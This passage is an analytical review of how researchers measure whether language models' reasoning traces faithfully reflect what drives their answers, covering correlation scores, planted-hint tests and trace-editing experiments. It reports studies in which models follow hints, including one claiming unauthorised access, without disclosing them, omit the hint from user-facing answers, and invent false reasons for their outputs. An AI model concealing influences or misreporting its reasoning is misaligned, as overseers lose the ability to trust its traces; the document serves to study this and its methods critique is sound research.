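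Also, a trace that fails the strict test is probably not useless. One surplus "unknown" is enough to fail it, and a model could still draw the right answer from such a trace. Mixtral may have benefited from the content of traces that the test rejected, which would not be a placebo effect.

### The phi coefficient

The main evidence for faithfulness is a correlation between two yes-or-no facts about each response: whether the trace passed the strict test and whether the final answer was correct. The phi coefficient measures how closely two such facts go together. Let *a* be the number of responses where both are right, *b* the number where only the trace is right, *c* the number where only the answer is right, and *d* the number where both are wrong. Then

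φ = (*ad* − *bc*) / √[(*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*)]

Phi is 1 if the trace and the answer are always either both right or both wrong. It is 0 if whether the trace is right gives no information about whether the answer is, and negative if right traces tend to come with wrong answers. It equals the Pearson correlation with "right" coded as 1 and "wrong" as 0.

Nickel and colleagues call a model faithful if phi is at least 0.4 and statistically significant. They also correlated answer correctness with the three partial-credit scores for traces, two of which appear here.

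| Model | Phi | LCS precision | Transition overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.584 | 0.398 | 0.435 |
| Llama 2 | 0.549 | 0.391 | 0.476 |
| DBRX | 0.489 | 0.235 | 0.224 |
| Mixtral | 0.429 | 0.304 | 0.281 |
| Vicuna | 0.342 | 0.516 | 0.501 |
| Yi | 0.306 | 0.245 | 0.229 |

All six values of phi are positive and significant, but those for Vicuna and Yi fall below the 0.4 threshold. The three largest models have the three highest values. Models with higher phi are not always more accurate, since Llama 2 has the second-highest phi but the lowest overall accuracy with a trace. The models rank differently on partial-credit scores, with Vicuna first and DBRX close to last. Nickel and colleagues take this as a reason to distrust those scores.

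The reported p-values are consistent with a sample of 136 responses per model, the full set of false-belief questions. However, Vicuna's accuracy figures cover 117 of those questions and Yi's cover 129, apparently because of faulty output. If the missing responses were counted in the correlation as failures of both trace and answer, they would have raised phi for these two models.

### The case for faithfulness

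Nickel and colleagues argue from the correlations that the models mostly follow their traces. Answers tend to be better when the beliefs in the trace are better, and they reason that this link would be weak if a model settled on an answer first and then made up beliefs to justify it. This suggests to them that wrong answers come from mistakes in the intermediate steps, and that better reasoning should therefore produce better answers. They acknowledge that other influences are present.

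The argument provides some evidence against one kind of unfaithfulness, in which a model writes arbitrary beliefs and answers separately. Such a model would have a phi near zero, and none of the six does. But a model could also make up reasoning to fit its answer. If it had already decided on "vegetables", it could write a sensible account of how Esther came to believe that, and if it had decided on "sweets", it could write an account that leads to that answer instead. The reasoning would match the answer in both cases, so phi would be high even though the answer came first.

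Researchers have also interpreted correlations of this size differently. *Comparing Inferential Strategies of Humans and Large Language Models in Deductive Reasoning* (2024) found a correlation of 0.45 between the soundness of models' reasoning on logic problems and the correctness of their final answers. That would pass the threshold for a faithful model here, but the paper calls it only moderate and treats it as a warning that a correct answer may not reflect sound reasoning, especially where a model can pick the right option by chance.

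### How shared difficulty produces the same number

The following analysis is new, not a published result. Two things can be correlated because one causes the other or because something else affects both. Here, the difficulty of the story is an obvious candidate for a shared cause, since a hard story makes both the trace and the answer more likely to be wrong.

A hypothetical model never uses its trace when answering. It works out the beliefs for the trace and the answer to the question in two separate attempts. It is given 100 easy questions, on which each attempt succeeds 90% of the time, and 100 hard ones, on which each succeeds 20% of the time. Within each group, the two attempts succeed or fail independently.

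| Questions | Both right | Only trace right | Only answer right | Both wrong | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 easy | 81 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| 100 hard | 4 | 16 | 16 | 64 | 0 |
| All 200 | 85 | 25 | 25 | 65 | 0.49 |

Within each group, phi is zero, as expected. Across all 200 questions, it is (85 × 65 − 25 × 25) / (110 × 90) = 4,900 / 9,900, or about 0.49. This model is faithful by the study's criterion, and its phi matches DBRX's, but replacing its trace with nonsense would not change any of its answers.

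The numbers are invented, but the dataset was built to vary in difficulty. Accuracy with a trace ranges from 24.2% on preposition replacement to 89.6% on the unaltered stories. The study's figures allow a rough estimate of how much this variation affects phi. If, within each story type, trace and answer are independent and traces are correct as often as answers are, any phi that remains comes entirely from differences between story types.

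| Model | Reported phi | Phi from story type alone |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.58 | 0.26 |
| Llama 2 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| DBRX | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| Mixtral | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| Vicuna | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| Yi | 0.31 | 0.24 |

On these assumptions, differences between story types could account for most of the correlation in Mixtral and Yi, and around half of it in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Vicuna. These figures are crude, because random variation in such small groups inflates them by roughly 0.05 to 0.08, and the study does not report how often traces were correct for each story type. But they also leave out differences in difficulty within a type, such as between a familiar scene and an odd one, and including those would raise the estimates.

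So story type probably does not explain all of the correlation in the larger models. The rest could come from the models using their traces, or equally from a misreading that affects both trace and answer. A model that takes "on the box" to mean "in the box" will get both wrong, even if it computes them separately. Phi cannot distinguish these explanations, however large the sample.

It would be better to compute phi separately for each story, across many sampled responses from the same model. Difficulty would then be constant, so it could not explain a correlation, although a misreading that occurred in only some samples still could. Nickel and colleagues set the models to give their most probable output, so each question has only one response per prompt.

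### Faithfulness and accuracy are different quantities

The underlying problem is that phi is calculated from two measures of correctness, neither of which refers to the process that produced the answer. Evidence from other tasks suggests that faithfulness and correctness need not go together. In *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026) studied mathematics problems and questions that require combining several facts. They drew a graph of each trace, linking every step to the earlier steps needed to derive it. They then measured how much of the model's prediction of a step, or of the answer, depended on earlier steps outside those links. They considered a trace less faithful when this share was larger.

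This score had no consistent relation to whether the answer was correct. For Qwen3-30B, the largest model tested, unfaithfulness at the answer step was slightly lower for wrong answers than for right ones on both mathematics sets, but higher on the multi-fact questions. The more an answer depended on steps that did not support it, however, the less confident the model was in the words of that answer. Liu and colleagues did not test belief stories, and their score measures which steps a model relies on, not whether those steps are true. Still, if dependence on the stated reasoning can vary without a change in accuracy, accuracy is a poor measure of that dependence.

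Accuracy has distorted a faithfulness score before. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) examined a measure based on whether a model gives the same answer with and without its trace. Some models that performed no better than chance scored as highly unfaithful because they favoured particular answer options whatever the trace contained. After a correction for this habit, unfaithfulness rose almost in line with accuracy across models. That measure tends to make capable models look less faithful, whereas Phi, on this dataset, is highest for the most accurate of the six. Two faithfulness scores can thus move in opposite directions as models improve, and accuracy may be responsible for part of the movement in each.

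### When the last belief is already the answer

The strict test requires a trace to end on the correct belief. On a false-belief question, that belief is usually the answer itself, such as "vegetables" in the paper-bag story, so a model whose trace passes only has to copy the answer from the trace into the answer field.

A model that copies its answer from the end of a trace depends on the trace, but not on the earlier steps. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) separated copying from use of the earlier steps by giving models traces whose reasoning and closing answer line could each be right or wrong. With corrupted reasoning and a correct answer line, accuracy was 95% for a 3-billion-parameter model and 98.7% for an 8-billion-parameter model. With correct reasoning and a wrong answer line, it fell to 40% and 35.3%, and most responses repeated the wrong answer. If the six models behaved similarly,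 a correct trace would nearly always come with a correct answer, even if "unknown, unknown, unknown, unknown" had no effect on that answer.

The strict test can also make phi too low. When a model writes "sweets, vegetables" and then answers "vegetables", the trace fails but the answer is correct. Phi counts this as a mismatch, although the answer is the last belief in the trace. Suppose a model always answers with its last stated belief, and out of 100 traces, 30 are correct throughout, 50 contain an early mistake but end correctly, and 20 end wrongly. Phi is then only 0.33, even though every answer agrees with its trace. Vicuna and Yi may have missed the threshold for this reason, so neither their low values nor Llama 3's high value is evidence of whether a model's reasoning is faithful.

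### What happens to phi when models stop making mistakes

If every answer is correct, *b* and *d* are both zero, so the denominator of the formula is zero and phi is undefined. The same happens if every trace is correct. Llama 3, Yi and DBRX all reached 100% on the unaltered stories with a trace, so phi cannot measure their faithfulness on those stories.

When accuracy is close to perfect, phi is defined but depends on very few responses. For example, if 100 responses include two wrong traces and two wrong answers, phi is 1 when the mistakes fall on the same two questions, 0.49 when they share one question, and −0.02 when they share none. A single chance overlap can therefore change a model's rating from unfaithful to faithful. Phi becomes less informative as models improve, and estimating it with any precision for a current model that solves nearly all of these stories would require a much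 harder set.

### A direct score for agreement

The material Nickel and colleagues collected can answer a simpler question without running the models again. On a question about the character's belief, the answer that the trace implies is its last entry. Trace–answer agreement is then

agreement = responses whose answer matches the last stated belief / all responses with a readable trace

The score can be computed even when a model's accuracy is perfect, and it does not penalise a model for early mistakes in the trace that it later corrects. It also needs no gold annotation, so it covers every question about what the character believes, including those where she has looked inside the bag. Each of the 68 tasks has eight of these belief questions, so the score covers 544 questions instead of 136.

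The gold annotation can be used to split the score into two parts. When the last stated belief is correct, agreement is easy to get, because a model that solved the story twice would reach the same answer both times. When the last stated belief is wrong, the model can either repeat its mistake or give the right answer. A model that often gives the right answer after a wrong trace is getting it from somewhere other than the stated beliefs. *The Last Word Often Wins* reports one such figure, the share of responses that agree with a wrong closing line.

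If the trace ends on "unknown" and the model answers "sweets", the answer goes beyond the stated belief, so it seems right to count that as a disagreement. But if the final question forces a choice between two objects, no answer would agree with "unknown", so the response should be left out.

The score also needs a baseline. In the invented example with 200 questions, suppose each story has two possible contents and a trace counts as right if the last belief it states is right. The trace and answer then match in 150 cases, 85 where both are right and 65 where both are wrong, so a model that makes no use of its trace still reaches 75% agreement. On these stories, 80% agreement would mean little, but 99% would rule out the trace and answer being two independent attempts of this sort.

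The control questions help test whether a model is copying its answer from the end of its trace. In the paper-bag story, a model that has just written "vegetables" as Esther's belief may be asked what is really in the bag. The right answer is "sweets", so a model that repeats the end of its trace will get it wrong. Accuracy on control questions dropped when the models wrote traces. Copying would cause such a drop, but so could the longer prompt and its worked example. Counting how many of the new errors repeat the last stated belief would help distinguish between these explanations.

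Agreement could be close to 100% even if a model derives both the trace and the answer from a single reading of the story, so the score cannot replace an intervention on the trace.

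## Tests that plant a hint and see whether the trace mentions it

A hint test changes the prompt, whereas correlation and agreement scores compare things a model has already written. Researchers plant a hint that points to a particular answer and check whether the model switches to that answer. If it does, they know the hint influenced the answer and can check whether the trace mentions it.

### The method step by step

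1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask the question again with a cue that favours a different option, such as a sentence reporting a professor's opinion.
3. Keep only the cases where the model switches to the cued option.
4. Read the trace in each of these cases and decide whether it acknowledges the cue.

The result is a single rate:

acknowledgement rate = switches whose trace acknowledges the cue / all switches to the cued option

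If a model switches its answer on 150 of 500 questions and acknowledges the cue in 45 of those cases, its rate is 30%. The other 350 questions are excluded from the calculation. Most papers call this the faithfulness rate, but "acknowledgement rate" is more accurate.

Steps 3 and 4 are both open to error. A model may answer the same question differently on different runs, so some switches would have happened without the cue, and a trace that doesn't mention the cue in those cases isn't leaving out a reason for the answer. Deciding what counts as an acknowledgement takes judgement, because a trace may mention the professor only in passing or may give the professor's opinion as the reason for the answer. Researchers usually leave this decision to another language model.

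Turpin and colleagues introduced the test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), using GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In one experiment, they gave the models worked examples in which the correct option was always in the same position, and the models often chose that position for the new question too. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks, and the written explanations never mentioned the order of the options. When the bias favoured a wrong answer, the models still produced detailed arguments for it.

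### Two reasoning models in 2025

Those early models wrote a trace only when prompted. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) applied the test to two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. The questions came from MMLU, which has exam questions across academic subjects, and GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions. The six kinds of hint ranged from fairly neutral ones, such as a professor's opinion or metadata containing an answer, to more troubling ones, such as a message with the answer and a claim that the model had gained unauthorised access to the system.

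Claude's traces mentioned the hint in 25% of cases and R1's in 39%. For the group of hints that included unauthorised access, the figures were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Traces that left out the hint were substantially longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

Anthropic also tested whether training could raise these rates. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers to hard mathematics and coding problems raised them at first, by a relative 63% on MMLU and 41% on GPQA, but they then levelled off at 28% and 20%. In a separate experiment, Anthropic rewarded the model for choosing wrong answers that matched a hint. The model learned to follow the hint on more than 99% of prompts, but in more than half of the training environments it acknowledged doing so less than 2% of the time.

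According to the post, one reason for caution is that the questions may have been too easy to require a trace. On a harder task, a model might have to write down whatever information it used. However, models acknowledged hints less often on the harder questions in this study, so difficulty alone does not seem to make models acknowledge them.

### Twelve open models and two ways of judging them

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models. Each model answered 498 MMLU and GPQA questions without a hint and then with each of six hints, 41,832 runs in all. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer. Five were written into the prompt and together caused 10,276 switches. The sixth reordered the options and caused only 186, which Young left out of the rates for each kind of hint.

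Claude Sonnet 4 was the main judge and decided whether the trace depended on the hint or only mentioned it. A second procedure searched for phrases such as "professor believes" and counted any match as an acknowledgement. It sent only the remaining traces to a panel of three other models.

| Hint | Switches | Acknowledged, Claude as judge (%) | Acknowledged, phrases then panel (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
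| The model's supposed earlier answer | 650 | 35.5 | 68.6 |
| A professor's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| Metadata with an answer key | 1,531 | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| What the automatic grader expects | 2,829 | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| An answer from unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4 | 88.4 |
| All five | 10,276 | 69.7 | 82.6 |

When the hint was a professor's opinion, the results depended heavily on the judge. Nearly every trace mentioned the professor, but Claude, acting as the judge, found that only about half relied on the opinion.

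With Claude as judge, rates ran from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's size barely predicted its rate. Some models' ranks changed a lot between the two procedures, although Young describes the ranking as stable. Qwen3.5-27B was seventh with one and first with the other, while OLMo-3.1-32B-Think fell from third to ninth. A rate from a hint test is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the researchers defined an acknowledgement.

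In a further comparison, keywords related to the hint appeared in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of the final responses shown to users. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. The keyword count is generous, since its figure for traces is well above the 69.7% that Claude accepted. Young interprets the gap as models recognising the hint and suppressing it in their responses. A simpler explanation may be that responses to multiple-choice questions contain little more than the chosen letter. Either way, someone who reads only the final response will miss most of the acknowledgements.

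### Helpful and harmful hints

Cornish and Rogers (2025), in *Examining the Faithfulness of Deepseek R1's Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, used hints that were sometimes right, whereas Young's were always wrong. They tested R1 on 445 puzzles about the order of objects, such as birds on a branch. Every hint pointed to option A, which was correct in 146 puzzles and wrong in the other 299. The strong version of the hint was a developer's note giving A as the correct answer, and the weak version was a user's guess.

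| Hint | Mentioned when helpful | Mentioned when harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 6 of 146 (4%) | 89 of 299 (29.8%) |
| Strong | 2 of 146 (1.4%) | 283 of 299 (94.6%) |

These are shares of all responses, including those where the answer stayed the same, so they are not acknowledgement rates as defined above. Without a hint, R1 solved all but one of the puzzles, and it rarely changed its answer when given one. The strong hint moved it from a correct answer to A in only 31 cases, and it acknowledged the hint in 30 of them.

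R1 may not have mentioned the helpful hints because it solved the puzzles without using them. Cornish and Rogers reply that the model still had to choose to ignore the hint, and that a faithful trace would report this choice. That reply is weak, because a model can fail to use a sentence without deciding anything about it. Their better evidence comes from the puzzles where A was correct. R1 wrote that it was rechecking its work, or considered another arrangement, in 62.3% of these puzzles without a hint and in 45.2% with the strong hint. So the hint apparently changed what R1 wrote even when R1 did not mention it, although it may have changed only the wording and not the underlying computation.

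A wrong hint gives the model something to discuss in its trace because it conflicts with the answer the model has worked out. Tests that use only wrong hints may therefore overstate how often a trace would reveal an influence that agrees with the model's reasoning.

Researchers have run several versions of the test on R1. The table includes a result from *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025).

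| Study | Questions | Hints | R1's acknowledgement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | MMLU and GPQA | Six kinds | 39% |
| Chua and Evans | MMLU | Cues such as a professor's opinion | 59% |
| Young | MMLU and GPQA | More explicit versions of the six kinds | 74.8% |
| Cornish and Rogers | Ordering puzzles | Developer's note | 97% (30 of 31) |

Young attributes the difference from Anthropic's figure to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. The rates describe R1 only under the conditions tested.

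### Cues that arrive through tools

In all these studies, the cue is in the text of the question. A model working as an agent also receives information from emails, files and web pages that it opens with tools. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) built FACE-Eval to test whether the source of a cue matters. They ran it on 15 open-weight models, including some of the largest released in 2026, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6.

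The questions have no single correct answer. In one, a county board is about to vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and the cue reveals whether the user is liberal or conservative. An explicit cue summarises the user's preference, while an implicit one consists of raw material, such as the user's emails or browsing history, from which the model has to infer it. Either kind can appear, with identical wording, in the user's message or in the result of a tool call.

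Gema and colleagues counted a trace as acknowledging the cue only if it stated an intention to tailor the answer to the preference. They combined this with how often answers followed the cue:

unacknowledged adoption = share of answers that follow the cue × (1 − acknowledgement rate)

For example, if half the answers follow the cue and 40% of those acknowledge it, unacknowledged adoption is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. This number is useful because a low acknowledgement rate matters less in a model that rarely follows the cue.

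All 15 models acknowledged cues less often in tool results than in user messages, and less often when the cues were implicit than when they were explicit. With explicit and implicit cues combined, the difference in acknowledgement between user messages and tool results ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Models adopted cues without acknowledging them 3 to 21 points more often when the cues came from tool results. Eleven of the models took a separate test in which they only had to identify the preference. Each got it right more than 80% of the time, so inability to read the cue is unlikely to explain most of the omissions.

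Gema and colleagues then instructed the models to name the source of any relevant information and say how it had shaped the answer. This narrowed the gap in unacknowledged adoption on seven models and widened it on four. On four of the seven, the gap narrowed mostly because unacknowledged adoption rose for user messages, so the smaller gap was not much of an improvement. Telling the models that a system would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close the gap either.

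The strict definition of acknowledgement lowers all of these rates. A trace that mentions the user's politics and argues for the matching position still counts as unacknowledged if it never connects the two. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026), which reuses the test, also tells its judge to record no acknowledgement when in doubt. The differences between conditions are more informative than the rates, though a judge might be worse at recognising acknowledgements of tool results. The researchers also wrote the tool calls into the conversation rather than letting the models decide whether to make them.

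The test is also harder to interpret when developers show only a summary of a model's reasoning. If the summary doesn't mention the hint, the model may have left it out of its reasoning, or the summarizer may have dropped it.

### Is leaving out the hint unfaithful?

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025; published at ACL 2026) is a direct reply to an earlier version of the paper by Barez and colleagues. They argue that hint tests confuse an unfaithful trace with an incomplete one. A neural network performs many computations in parallel, and a trace has to compress them into a short sequence of sentences. The trace will leave things out, but what remains may still reflect the model's reasoning.

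One study reproduced the usual result with three small models on three sets of questions that require combining several facts. When the models switched answers after a hint, at least 80% of their traces omitted the hint. Many of these same traces passed other faithfulness tests, which alter the trace or the model. In some models, more than half did.

A further analysis asked how much of the hint's effect passes through the trace. Let *x* be the question without the hint and *x*ₕ the question with it, and let *c* and *c*ₕ be the traces the model writes for each. The probability of the hinted answer given a question and a trace is *p*. Then

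direct effect = average of *p*(*x*ₕ, *c*) − *p*(*x*, *c*)

indirect effect = average of *p*(*x*, *c*ₕ) − *p*(*x*, *c*)

The direct effect is measured by adding the hint but keeping the original trace. The indirect effect is measured by keeping the original question but using the trace written with the hint present. When the hint was the professor's opinion, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three models and all three sets of questions, even though the traces did not mention the hint. The traces therefore helped produce the answer.

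This is good evidence that the traces influenced the answers, but not that they were accurate. Suppose the professor's opinion leads a model to write a one-sided argument for option C, and the argument then makes C more likely. The argument helped produce the answer, but it will still mislead a reader about why the model argued for C.

Whether the one-sided argument counts as complete may depend on the definition. Jia and colleagues call a trace complete if the prompt gives no further information about the answer once the trace is known. The argument could meet that standard, because the hint's whole effect might pass through it. It would fail the standard of Barez and colleagues, who require a trace to disclose all the critical causes of the answer.

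### Asking more than once

To separate incompleteness from unfaithfulness, Zaman and Srivastava sampled 128 responses to each hinted question. They reasoned that if a model omits the hint only because it is compressing its reasoning, it should mention the hint in some other sample. If the trace is genuinely unfaithful, more samples should not help. Their measure, faithful@k, is the estimated chance that at least one of *k* traces acknowledges the hint:

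faithful@k = average over questions of 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here *n* is the number of samples that switch to the hinted answer, *c* is the number of those that acknowledge the hint, and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* samples from *n*.

When the hint was the professor's opinion, Google's Gemma-3-4B reached nearly 0.9 at *k* = 16, while the two small Llama models stayed below 0.5. When the hint was in metadata or in black squares marking an option, more samples made little difference to any of the three. Qwen-3-32B, a larger reasoning model, improved with more samples for all three kinds of hint, but most for the professor's opinion.

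A high value of faithful@k is compatible with a low acknowledgement rate. The following invented cases both have a rate of 10%.

| Pattern of acknowledgement | *k* = 1 | *k* = 4 | *k* = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| On every question, 4 of 40 traces acknowledge the hint | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.88 |
| On one question in ten, all 40 do; on the rest, none do | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

A rising curve therefore shows that acknowledgements are spread across many questions instead of concentrated on a few, but not why the other traces omit the hint. In the first row, 36 of the 40 traces omit it regardless of *k*, and someone monitoring a model normally gets only one trace.

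Zaman and Srivastava give two arguments against the worry that faithful@k picks out a few lucky samples, but neither works. They first argue that a steady rise does not fit random acknowledgement. However, the formula can never fall as *k* increases, and random acknowledgement at a rate of 10% gives roughly the first row of the table. They also argue that random acknowledgement would produce similar growth for every kind of hint. But a kind of hint that the model acknowledges once in a thousand samples would still score below 0.02 at *k* = 16, so its scores would look flat.

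A judge is also more likely to make at least one error as the number of samples grows. If a judge wrongly finds an acknowledgement in 5% of traces, the chance of at least one such error in 16 traces is 56%. When Zaman and Srivastava checked their judge against their own annotations, only 36% of the acknowledgements it reported were real. They repeated the comparison with other faithfulness tests on traces without any hint words, and their conclusions held, but this check did not cover faithful@k.

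### What defenders of the test can answer

The best answer to the objection is that the omitted hint is more than a minor detail. Barez and colleagues agree that a faithful trace need not describe every internal computation, but the test keeps only the cases where the model switched answers, so, apart from chance switches, the hint caused the switch.

Hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but they can also miss it. A trace may mention every planted hint even though its other steps play no part in the answer, or it may omit a cause of the answer that wasn't planted.

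How much an omission matters depends on why someone is reading the trace. METR, which evaluates AI models, suggests in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* that a trace is better understood as a scratchpad than as an account of the model's reasoning. On this view, a trace can be useful for many safety purposes without recording every influence. But if the reader wants to know what influenced an answer, leaving out the hint is a failure, whether it is called unfaithful or incomplete. Zaman and Srivastava's evidence does not remove that problem, but it does show that an omitted hint is poor grounds for concluding that the whole trace had no effect.

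### Planting a hint in a belief story

None of these 2025 and 2026 studies planted hints in false-belief tasks. FACE-Eval comes closest to theory of mind because its implicit cues require a model to infer what a user thinks or wants. But it scores whether the trace mentions tailoring the answer, not whether the trace describes the user correctly.

The milk story illustrates the difference. A model might correctly answer that Sally, who left before the milk was moved, will look in the fridge, but switch to "pantry" when the prompt adds the sentence "A professor thinks Sally will look in the pantry". Its trace for the new answer could take several forms.

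| Trace | Acknowledges the hint? | Correct about Sally? |
|---|---|---|
| Sally missed the move and thinks the milk is in the fridge, but the professor favours the pantry, so the answer is the pantry. | Yes | Yes |
| The professor favours the pantry, so Sally must have watched the move. | Yes | No |
| Sally watched the move, so she will look in the pantry. | No | No |

A hint test would pass the first two traces, even though the second invents an event to justify the professor's opinion. It would fail the third for omitting the professor, not for the false claim about Sally.

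These tests have nothing to score without a planted hint. If a model misreads who was in the room, its trace may include that mistake without omitting any cue. If the model recalls the answer from similar stories in its training data, researchers cannot add that influence to one prompt and leave it out of another. They could vary cues already present in a belief problem, such as its answer options, as they would a hint, but the test would still only show whether the trace mentions the influence of those cues.

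Simple belief stories are also not well suited to this test. When a story has only two containers, any change of answer, even a random one, matches the hint, so researchers would need to repeat the unhinted question many times to measure how often the model's answer changes without a hint. A capable model may also keep its original answer on stories this easy, as R1 did on most of the ordering puzzles, which would leave few changed answers to examine. Those few would probably come from the stories that were hardest for the model, so they would be weak evidence about its traces on the rest.

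## Tests that cut, edit or probe the trace

Some researchers cut or rewrite the trace and check whether the answer changes. Others read the network's internal state to estimate when the model's answer was fixed. Neither approach needs a hint planted in the prompt, so both work on a plain Sally-Anne story.

### Four tests from 2023

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues devised the tests that much later work adapts. They gave a 175-billion-parameter chat model eight sets of multiple-choice questions, sampled 100 traces for each question, and altered the traces in four ways.

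The truncation test cut the trace after each sentence and had the model answer at that point. If the model already gave its final answer after the first sentence, the rest of the trace probably made no difference. In the second test, another model rewrote one sentence to contain a mistake, and the original model continued from there. One trace correctly stated that 24% of the people who own a television own at least four. When this figure was changed to 20%, the model carried the mistake through to a result of 6%, which was not among the options, and then chose a wrong option.

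The other two tests check for useful computation that the words don't reveal. Paraphrasing the trace left accuracy about the same, which suggests that the exact wording didn't carry hidden information. Replacing the trace with a row of dots gave no improvement, so extra time to compute doesn't seem to explain why the trace helped.

Lanham and colleagues summarised the first two tests with an "area over the curve". The curve plots how often the answer matches the original against how much of the trace comes before the cut or the mistake. The area above it is zero if the answer never changes, and grows as the answer depends on more of the trace.

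| Questions | Accuracy without trace (%) | Accuracy with trace (%) | Area, truncation | Area, mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28 | 43 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42 | 43 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| MMLU (exam subjects) | 68 | 71 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96 | 96 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The trace changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, but less than 10% of the time on the three sets with the smallest areas. On LogiQA, the trace affected answers without improving them. Lanham and colleagues did not consider any of the tests proof of faithfulness, because each can rule out only one way for a trace to be unfaithful and they had no independent record of the model's reasoning to check the results against.

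Later researchers have adapted the tests. Zaman and Srivastava replace the whole trace with a single "..." and count the trace as faithful if the answer changes. This is a different use of filler text, since Lanham and colleagues measured whether the dots improved accuracy. *LIFT* (2025) replaces one step and measures the effect on the probability of the answer, not just whether the answer changes:

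score of a step = log *p*(answer | question, original trace) − log *p*(answer | question, edited trace)

This detects smaller effects. If an edit lowers the probability of "fridge" from 0.98 to 0.60, the model still answers "fridge", but the score is 0.49.

### Deleting one step at a time

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, tested 16 models by removing one sentence of the trace at a time. They call the share of sentences whose removal changes the answer "necessity". "Sufficiency" is the share of sentences that lead to the same answer when the model sees only that sentence of its trace. A model scores highly if its steps are often necessary and rarely sufficient:

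score = necessity × (1 − sufficiency)

On grade-school mathematics, o4-mini had a necessity of 87.5% and a sufficiency of 1.7%, for a score of 0.86. GPT-5.4 had a necessity of 8.8% and a sufficiency of 80.3%, for a score of 0.02. Kimi-K2.5's accuracy rose by 94 points when it wrote a trace, even though only 1.4% of its steps were necessary. Basu and Chakraborty conclude that the model needs to write steps but that the particular steps are interchangeable.

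However, the 94 points may not be a real gain in reasoning. Without a trace, Kimi-K2.5 also scored 3% on classifying reviews as positive or negative, and 0% under three other prompts. Guessing would give about 50%, so the model's answers were probably missing or unreadable.

Necessity can also be low for a faithful trace, because traces repeat information. Suppose a trace states that Sally saw the milk in the fridge, that she missed the move, and that she therefore thinks it is in the fridge. A reader could work out the answer from any two of these statements. Removing one sentence at a time would give a necessity of zero even for a model that relied entirely on its trace. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) avoids this problem by corrupting a step and cutting everything after it, so that no later step can correct the error.

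### Putting thoughts into the trace

Researchers can also add text that the model never wrote. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three reasoning models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Einstein appeared in over 99% of the lists. They then began the model's trace with an instruction to leave Einstein out, giving either a mild reason (pseudo-scientific groups have misused his name) or an extreme one (he is human, and "I hate human"). They did this for 50 such requests, with 45,000 samples in all.

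| Model | Expected item in list, no injection (%) | After mild thought (%) | After extreme thought (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7 | 43.6 | 26.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8 | 7.1 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6 | 13.9 | 7.8 |

The injected thoughts clearly affected the answers. But each one was effectively an instruction about what to answer, so the experiment shows that models follow such instructions in their traces. It doesn't show that they use their ordinary reasoning steps. The lists also have no correct answer that could lead the model to reject an injected thought.

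Hao and colleagues then asked the models why the item was missing. After extreme thoughts, R1 gave the injected reason in 5.1% of cases, Qwen3-235B in 17.9% and Qwen3-8B in 1.0%. After mild thoughts, the figures were 35.3%, 70.9% and 14.2%. The models often invented another reason, such as wanting a diversity of fields. These rates are probably too low, because the follow-up question apparently went to all 30,000 injected samples, including those where the item was still in the list. R1 kept the item in 43.6% of lists after mild thoughts, so it may have given the injected reason for up to 63% of the lists where the item was missing. Even corrected rates would only measure what a model reports when questioned later, which doesn't establish whether its trace affected the answer.

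Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*, inserted false steps whose consequences they had worked out in advance. One such step restated the options of a multiple-choice question with the labels shifted, so that the content of option A appeared under B. A model that accepted the step should move its answer by one letter, while a model that noticed the error should point it out and keep its answer. Xiong and colleagues counted both responses as faithful.

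On graduate-level science questions, six open reasoning models passed this test 29% to 46% of the time when the false step looked like ordinary reasoning, and 40% to 69% of the time when it looked like the model reconsidering its work. The models may give more weight to a step that begins by reconsidering earlier work.

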